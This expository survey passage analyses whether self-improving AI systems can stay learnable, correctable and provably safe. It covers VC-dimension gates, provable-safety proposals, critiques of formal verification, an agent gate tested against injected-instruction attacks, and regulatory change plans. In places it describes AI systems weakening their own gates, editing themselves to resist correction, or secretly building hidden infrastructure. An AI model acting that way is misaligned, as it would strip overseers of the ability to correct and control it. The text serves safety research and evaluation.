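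The largest test fine-tuned the 7.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting 1.26 million adapter weights over 200 steps. Of these steps, 158 stayed inside the ball and were accepted without a check, and the other 42 led to a check and a new centre. The weights ended 234 radii from the start, and no check failed. But each check used only ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens increased the number to 50, 20 of the 49 models checked failed, and the final model failed with a score of 0.98.

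Scrivens concludes that the guarantee of zero false acceptances doesn't depend on the choice of safety check. The final failure is hard to reconcile with that, because either the ball accepted a model that fails the check or the run continued from a model the check had rejected. The margin of 1.0 also appears to be the share of prompts the model passed. Such a share jumps when one answer changes, so no Lipschitz constant can bound it. Scrivens says that the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the safety check is adequate, and that computing valid constants at this scale remains the main open problem.

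### Learning needs a bounded family of models

A different argument concerns whether a self-improving system can still learn from its data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that can edit its own learning rule, architecture, memory or method of choosing edits. In their model, the agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately increases its utility, judged on the finite evidence it has. The paper first appeared as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

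At any moment, the agent can choose from a family of predictors, such as the functions its current architecture can compute. Statisticians measure the capacity of such a family by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that take the sign of a degree-9 polynomial in one variable can match any labels on 10 points, so their VC dimension is 10. If an agent keeps raising the degree because each increase fits its data better, the capacity grows without limit.

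The *reachable family* contains every predictor in every family that the agent could reach by its own edits. By the theorem, this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor close to the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

The proof applies classical results to this combined family. If its VC dimension is finite, enough examples bring the measured error of every predictor close to its true error, so the predictor with the lowest measured error has nearly the lowest true error in the family. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number m there are 2m inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose coin flips set the labels and the learner sees m examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen,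 and the learner can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 25%. Some predictor in the family labels all the inputs correctly, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

The union of all the families an agent can reach can be much larger than any family it uses at one time. A family with a single predictor has VC dimension zero, but an agent that can move from any such family to any other can reach every predictor. Wang and colleagues therefore require a limit on the union, and warn that limiting each family separately does not guarantee that the union is limited.

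The proof that an agent could cross the boundary by its own choices assumes that an edit that increases capacity without worsening the fit is always available, and that the agent's utility rewards capacity. The agent then accepts such edits forever. Rewarding capacity almost guarantees this outcome, so the proof is little evidence of how often real agents would behave this way. The boundary doesn't depend on the second assumption, since any agent free to increase its capacity without limit might do so for other reasons.

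### A gate for learning

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The first accepts an edit only if the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between the measured and true error of any permitted predictor, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The second accepts only predictors from a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

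Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, and an edit lowers the validation error from 30% to 25%. The old version's true error is then at least 28% and the new version's is at most 27%, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 1 point. With high probability, this holds for all accepted edits at once, even if the agent reuses the same validation set, because ε bounds the gap between validation and true error for every version in the permitted family.

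If the true error starts at 30% and the best permitted predictor has 10% error, the agent can make at most 20 such edits. The gate would therefore fail Scrivens's second condition, which requires infinitely many accepted changes, even though it could lead to that predictor. A system that moves back and forth forever inside a small ball would satisfy the condition.

The validation gate needs many more examples when the family is large. The gap ε is roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples, ignoring constants. For ε = 2%, a family with a VC dimension of 1,000 needs about 2.5 million examples, and one with a VC dimension of 10 million needs about 25 billion. A network the size of CNN7 can have a VC dimension of at least 10 million, yet such networks learn to classify new photographs well from 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues accept that modern networks often perform far better than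 these worst-case bounds predict, but they claim that an agent that keeps expanding its family can't rely on this, because no general guarantee covers it. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, while an agent that acts in the world influences the data it sees.

### Bounded capacity and provability

Limiting a system's capacity does not make it verifiable. Every CNN7 has the same architecture, so retraining one any number of times keeps it within a family of finite capacity. But an adversarially trained CNN7 is almost impossible to verify, while a verifier can settle many images for one trained with interval bounds. The capacity theorem applies equally to both. It also guarantees only average error on data like the training data, not error on the worst input in a box.

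A class of provable networks can also have unlimited capacity. A theorem by Baader and colleagues implies that ReLU networks of unlimited size with tight interval bounds can match any labelling of any number of distinct points, so this class has infinite VC dimension.

If a verifier must read every weight within a fixed time, it can handle only networks up to a certain size, and ReLU networks of limited size have finite capacity. Restricting a system to networks that can be verified within that time therefore also preserves learnability, though the capacity limit may be far too loose to be useful. Limiting capacity does not ensure that networks can be verified, so an argument for doing so is not by itself an argument for requiring verifiability.

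### From learnability to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) have since applied their theorem to whether people can correct a self-modifying system. Their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argues that besides passing safety tests today, a system should be *teachable*, meaning that after any permitted series of self-edits it can still take in new feedback, rules and goals and apply them generally. If a system's capacity grows far beyond the amount of feedback people can provide, it may learn each correction as a special case and leave the rest of its behavior unchanged.

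Wang and colleagues use the theorem to address growing capacity, but they are also concerned that an agent might remove concepts its current task doesn't need, or make itself less sensitive to feedback, and then be unable to learn what people want to teach it. The capacity theorem does not prevent this. A system with only one possible behavior has VC dimension zero and counts as perfectly learnable, because "learnable" compares it only with the best predictor in its own family. They therefore add a *learnability floor*, which requires the gate to reject any edit that leaves the system too hard to correct. They suggest testing this by giving the system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behavior changes.

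The paper also addresses the objection that developers should limit a system's actions instead of keeping it teachable. It accepts that such limits reduce immediate harm, but argues that a system can obey them while changing in ways that make later corrections ineffective. Another objection is that keeping a system adaptable lowers its performance. The paper argues that a limited loss should be accepted in high-stakes systems, but doesn't estimate its size.

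The experiment is a small simulation in which one model stops training at a fixed budget and another trains for more than twice as long. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first model and 0.058 for the second, but the standard deviations were 0.034 and 0.037. After the same set of corrections, accuracy improved by 0.50 percentage points in the first model and 0.44 in the second, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Neither model edited its own learning process, so the experiment shows at most a weak effect of longer training.

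The gates in both arguments also need protection from the system they restrict. Scrivens's model places the gate outside the system. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that controls its own gate may have a reason to weaken it, and that a second gate guarding the first would also need guarding. In their 2026 paper, they suggest monitors that the agent cannot alter, approval by an outside system, or limits built into the hardware. They acknowledge that each option has shortcomings and do not claim to have solved the problem.

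## Whether provability could be required of a self-improving system

The theorems on gates give reasons to limit what a self-improving system may become, but they don't show that it must be limited to a class of provable models. A regulator or developer could still require provability by forbidding any new version to run until a verifier has proved a stated property of it. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described an extreme form of this idea, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A safety rule would require less, because a new version could pass without improving on the last one.

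### What the rule would have to fix

The rule needs a property, a verifier, a time budget for each version, someone to run the check, and a procedure for versions that fail. All of these are easy to supply for the smaller drone controller of Shi and colleagues. The property is that the drone returns to hovering from anywhere in a stated region. The verifier is α,β-CROWN, and a few minutes are enough for each version. Anyone with the weights and the formula for the drone's motion can run the check. If a new version fails, the old controller keeps flying the drone, since its proof still holds for its weights.

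A verifier that runs out of time hasn't shown that a version is unsafe, but a strict rule has to reject that version. The result then depends on the verifier, as it did when α,β-CROWN and PyRAT checked the same CIFAR-100 networks. If the rule left the choice of verifier open, developers could dispute every rejection. If it specified one, regulators would have to revise the rule whenever tools improved or someone found a bug.

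In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that developers attach a machine-readable proof to their software. Chips would check the proof and would not run software without one. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. It relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, and a checker for ordinary mathematical proofs can be a few hundred lines long.

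Proofs about neural networks are less convenient to check. A checker for a branch-and-bound proof still has to compute bounds for every closed branch. It can skip the branches that the search split further, which make up about half of the tree, and it doesn't have to look for good slopes. But α,β-CROWN went through 2.7 billion boxes for the larger drone, so even a checker with little code would run for a long time.

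### The case for requiring proof

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems that can find and exploit almost any weakness, so they don't trust a system that is merely hard to break. No attacker, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They therefore argue that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never escapes or invents a bioweapon should state that requirement formally and run only versions that provably meet it. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

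In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary. He ended by proposing a law that would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what such a guarantee would contain. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. They require a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. For REVEL's car, the formula for the next speed is the world model, the speed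 limit is the specification, and the proof of the invariant is the verifier's result.

Their main argument is that testing is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A car that drives a million miles without an accident probably has an accident rate below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

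The proposal doesn't require certainty. It also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of harm and, in some cases, an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. A developer could deploy a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down, or move to a safe mode. A car's controller can't just switch off on the road, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup, much like REVEL's shield.

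Their most important claim for a system that changes often is that each further check takes less work. Testing has to start again with every new system, whereas a specification and a verification method, once developed, can be reused for all later systems. This is plausible for the specification and the world model, but less so for the proof search, at least for neural networks trained with the current methods. Complete verification can take far longer than training, and the next version would need the whole search again.

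### Writing the specification

The properties that researchers have proved about neural networks are short formulas about measurable quantities. Nobody has such a formula for a general-purpose agent, a difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe. For example, a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is hard to formalize because harm depends on countless facts about the reader and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental and not merely practical.

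The most detailed public exchange on these questions began with Dickson (2024), *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Omohundro argued that developers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems with verification in mind. One reader asked in reply how anyone could prove that a program will not set off an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, since a series of ordinary requests might do it. The reader thought that developers could one day prove that a program behaves as its owner intends, but that proving it threatens nothing else would first require describing every way in which the rest of the world could go wrong.

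When another reader asked whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, using software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak signals. These properties are far easier to write down than "do no harm". The reader objected that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that hidden systems could be a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

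Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples of specifications that engineers could write soon, such as requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. They also point out that engineers can specify the behavior of a whole system even when nobody can write a specification for its parts. No one has formally defined what it means to recognize a pedestrian, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" can be made precise given a model of the street.

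Their more general reply is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, so the problem is not unique to proof. This is only partly convincing, because developers can train a model on people's judgments about examples without writing down the rule behind them, while verification requires a written rule. The nearest substitute is a second neural network trained to recognize harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues include among their options. A proof would then show that the second network's harm score stays low, but it would not rule out harm that the network fails to recognize.

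### A proof about a model of the world

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating software faults alone would still leave roughly 40% of missions failing.

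For biology, he compares what a proof might need with what scientists can do. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show its effects. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, has made the same complaint. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that asking for a proof that synthesized DNA is safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

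A reader of Dickson's post replied that the real proposal was only to build DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which is weaker than the proposal Dickson attacked. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose that limited property, but another of their examples goes further, requiring a model of how molecular structure relates to disease and a bound on the risk that a given sequence has harmful applications. Engineers could prove that a machine correctly compares each order with a fixed list of sequences, but that proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

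*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro replied to Dickson that known physics already covers all of ordinary experience. Even if he is right, known physics doesn't supply a usable world model. Another participant in that discussion observed that engineers seldom derive their models of friction or fluids from the fundamental laws. They fit them to measurements, and each model works only in its own setting.

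Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be wrong in places and want the guarantee to reflect that. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps, which a controller acting ten times a second takes in less than two minutes. Raising the guarantee to 99% over the same number of steps requires ε to be about 0.00001.

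They also suggest that a model of human behavior should allow a set of possible actions and that the verifier should check the system against each of them. REVEL's worst-case dynamics treat disturbances this way. But the wider the set, the fewer actions are safe for the system. In the car example, disturbances change the speed by at most 0.01 per step. If they could change it by 0.2, the first shield would no longer be safe, because it brakes only gently at a speed of 1 and the next speed could be 1.19. A safe controller would have to brake twenty times as hard. People are much less predictable than gusts of wind, so an agent that had to be safe against everything they might do could end up doing very little.

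Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather analyze particular threats. But checking a model and analyzing threats overlap more than he allows. A regulator can dispute a written assumption, and a monitor can watch for signs that the assumption has failed and hand control to the backup. Still, we can't be more confident in the system than we are in the model, and for an agent that deals with the public, the model is the weakest part.

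Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell at all. He expects that guarantees would need continuous physical inspection, which leading laboratories are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro do plan for physical security, with tools such as a sensor that provably erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it.

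### What developers would give up

Restricting a network to a class whose properties can be proved lowers its performance, as it did for the certified image classifiers and the language model with a small Lipschitz bound. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to skip any burdensome safety measure. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore make a provability requirement unavoidable, through a global standard for chips and operating systems. A requirement that bound only some developers would give the others an advantage.

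Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems in use will not be neural networks, because networks seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and people would run verified programs that implement them. Tegmark (2025) calls the method *vericoding* in *Provably Safe AI*, the second talk with that title. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification. The success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the code already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

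A failed attempt does no damage, since nobody runs the program without a proof. The larger uncertainty is how much of a network's ability anyone can turn into a program. In one demonstration, Tegmark's group trained a small network to add binary numbers, converted it automatically to Python, and proved in Dafny that the result adds all numbers correctly, but addition already has a short algorithm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how she recognizes her mother. Tegmark conjectures that the share of knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence, but the success rates don't test this.

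Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a world with AI tools but no agents would be unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Tegmark's proposal would have to prevent people from turning the neural networks that write the programs into agents this way.

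Some of the strongest advocates of proof have agreed that, with current models and methods, quantitative and formal verification cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may change this. That judgment appears in the list of research priorities that Song and colleagues drew up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, all co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, helped plan the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it. Until the methods improve, a law that required proof of a frontier model's behavior would amount to a ban. Tegmark seems willing to accept that, since he argues that verified tools can deliver most of the benefits if developers take their time.

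### Requiring proof of only a part

A less drastic rule would require proofs about whatever stands between the model and the world, but not about the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows this, since it covers a system whose core remains uninterpretable as long as a verifier approves its outputs. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro described a trusted system that accepts designs and actions from an untrusted AI only if they come with proofs. Song and colleagues also include proofs about the containment measures and other software around a model. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, built such software for an agent that can change its own rules.

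| What needs a proof | Example | Work after the network changes | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's behavior | Drone controllers (Shi and colleagues) | A new proof, in under a minute or about 50 minutes | Whether the formula for the drone's motion is accurate |
| Each action | REVEL's shield (Anderson and colleagues) | None, but a check before every action | Whether the formula for the environment is accurate |
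| The gate around a model | Agent software (Soni) | None, unless the gate changes too | Whether an approved action is harmful |
| Programs that a model writes | Vericoding (Tegmark) | None for programs already proved | Whether the specification expresses what people want |

In Soni's software, Antahkarana, a model can propose an action but can't carry it out. One component scores the proposal for novelty and risk, and another, the control ring, uses the score to decide whether to allow the action. If the ring allows the action, it issues a signed token that works once, for that action only. The components that act on the world require a token, and the central claim is that no action happens without one.

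To check this, Soni wrote a simplified model of the ring, the tokens and the supervisor, and a program that visited all 291 of the model's reachable states. In every state, each action had a token, no token worked twice, and an agent stopped acting once the supervisor had paused it. To confirm that the program could detect violations, he also made three broken versions of the model, each allowing one violation. The program found all three in four to eight steps. The detailed account covers only these three rules, although a later summary describes the same check as covering all six core rules.

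The proof covers whether an action has permission but not whether the ring was right to grant it. The scoring function is a learned component outside the simplified model, so if it gives a harmful action a low score, the ring issues a valid token and the action goes ahead without breaking any proved rule. Soni's evidence about the ring's judgment comes from testing. With a 7-billion-parameter model proposing the actions, the software blocked all 432 attacks that tried to plant instructions. If those attacks were a random sample, the true failure rate would be below about 0.7% with 95% confidence, but real attackers adapt to the defense.

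The software can make its own policy stricter without asking, but a person must approve any loosening. It can propose changes only to policy rules, such as the score above which it notifies someone, and its proposals can't refer to the code that evaluates them. In one demonstration, it lowered that threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. Because the system can only become more cautious on its own, people have to approve some loosening if it becomes too strict to be useful.

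A later release lets the system improve its abilities as well, under a second gate that accepts a change only if accuracy on verified answers rises and the change passes adversarial tests. Soni checked the logic of this gate on all 72 combinations of inputs. In a run with a small language model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected one change that raised only the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Any rise in accuracy, however small, meets the gate's accuracy requirement, so a proof that the gate follows its rule doesn't show that the gains it accepts are real rather than due to chance. The gate that Wang, Dorchen and Jin proposed requires a gain larger than sampling error could explain.

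Soni reports that the six core rules did not change over six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. He acknowledges that this does not prove anything about future releases, that the checks cover small models of the software and not the full implementation, and that he evaluated his own work. To keep the simplified model consistent with the code, he replays recorded actions through the model. The model accepted a million legal but synthetic records and rejected a forged one.

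### Existing rules for changing learned components

Regulators already approve systems that will change, and none of the schemes described here requires a mathematical proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software submit a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, as long as each one follows the plan and passes its tests.

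The plan therefore specifies most of what a provability rule would have to specify. It sets performance targets as the property to check and tests on data as the way to check it. The maker runs the tests, and a version that misses its targets is not authorized under the plan. A proof could serve as one of the tests. The certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would suit such a plan well, because the FDA could approve the limits on the weights before the maker trained any new version.

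The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about change. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning applies to models whose weights are fixed before approval, so it excludes systems that keep learning in service. The paper sets objectives for *learning assurance*, which covers the data, the training process and the testing of the result. It treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is robust.

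Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with the FDA's approval of drugs, but drug companies show safety through clinical trials, which yield statistical evidence. The comparison therefore supports a quantitative bound, the weaker half of Tegmark's proposed law, better than it supports proof.

### Fitting verification between versions

Whether a time budget is realistic depends on what counts as a new version. If a laboratory releases one every four weeks, it has 672 hours between releases. That is easily enough for complete verification of a CIFAR-10 network, which takes five to six days on one graphics processor, but not for a language model. At Ataei's speed of about 15 hours per prompt for GPT-2 small, his machine could cover about 44 prompts in four weeks. More machines could cover more prompts, but nobody can yet combine the certificates into a proof about the model's output.

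A self-improving system may use each new set of weights to help choose the next, without waiting for a release. If it does, the rule has to apply during training as well. Scrivens's published radius allows a model the size of Qwen-7B 2.3 steps between checks, so a run of 10,000 steps would need more than 4,000 full checks. If each check took an hour and they ran one after another, they would take about six months.

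A gate outside the network is much easier to keep verified. Soni's checker goes through its 291 states in seconds and runs automatically whenever the code changes, and retraining the model behind the gate doesn't affect the result. When the agent is running, the gate and the component that chooses which model to use add 0.021 milliseconds to each request, compared with about 270 milliseconds for the model's answer.
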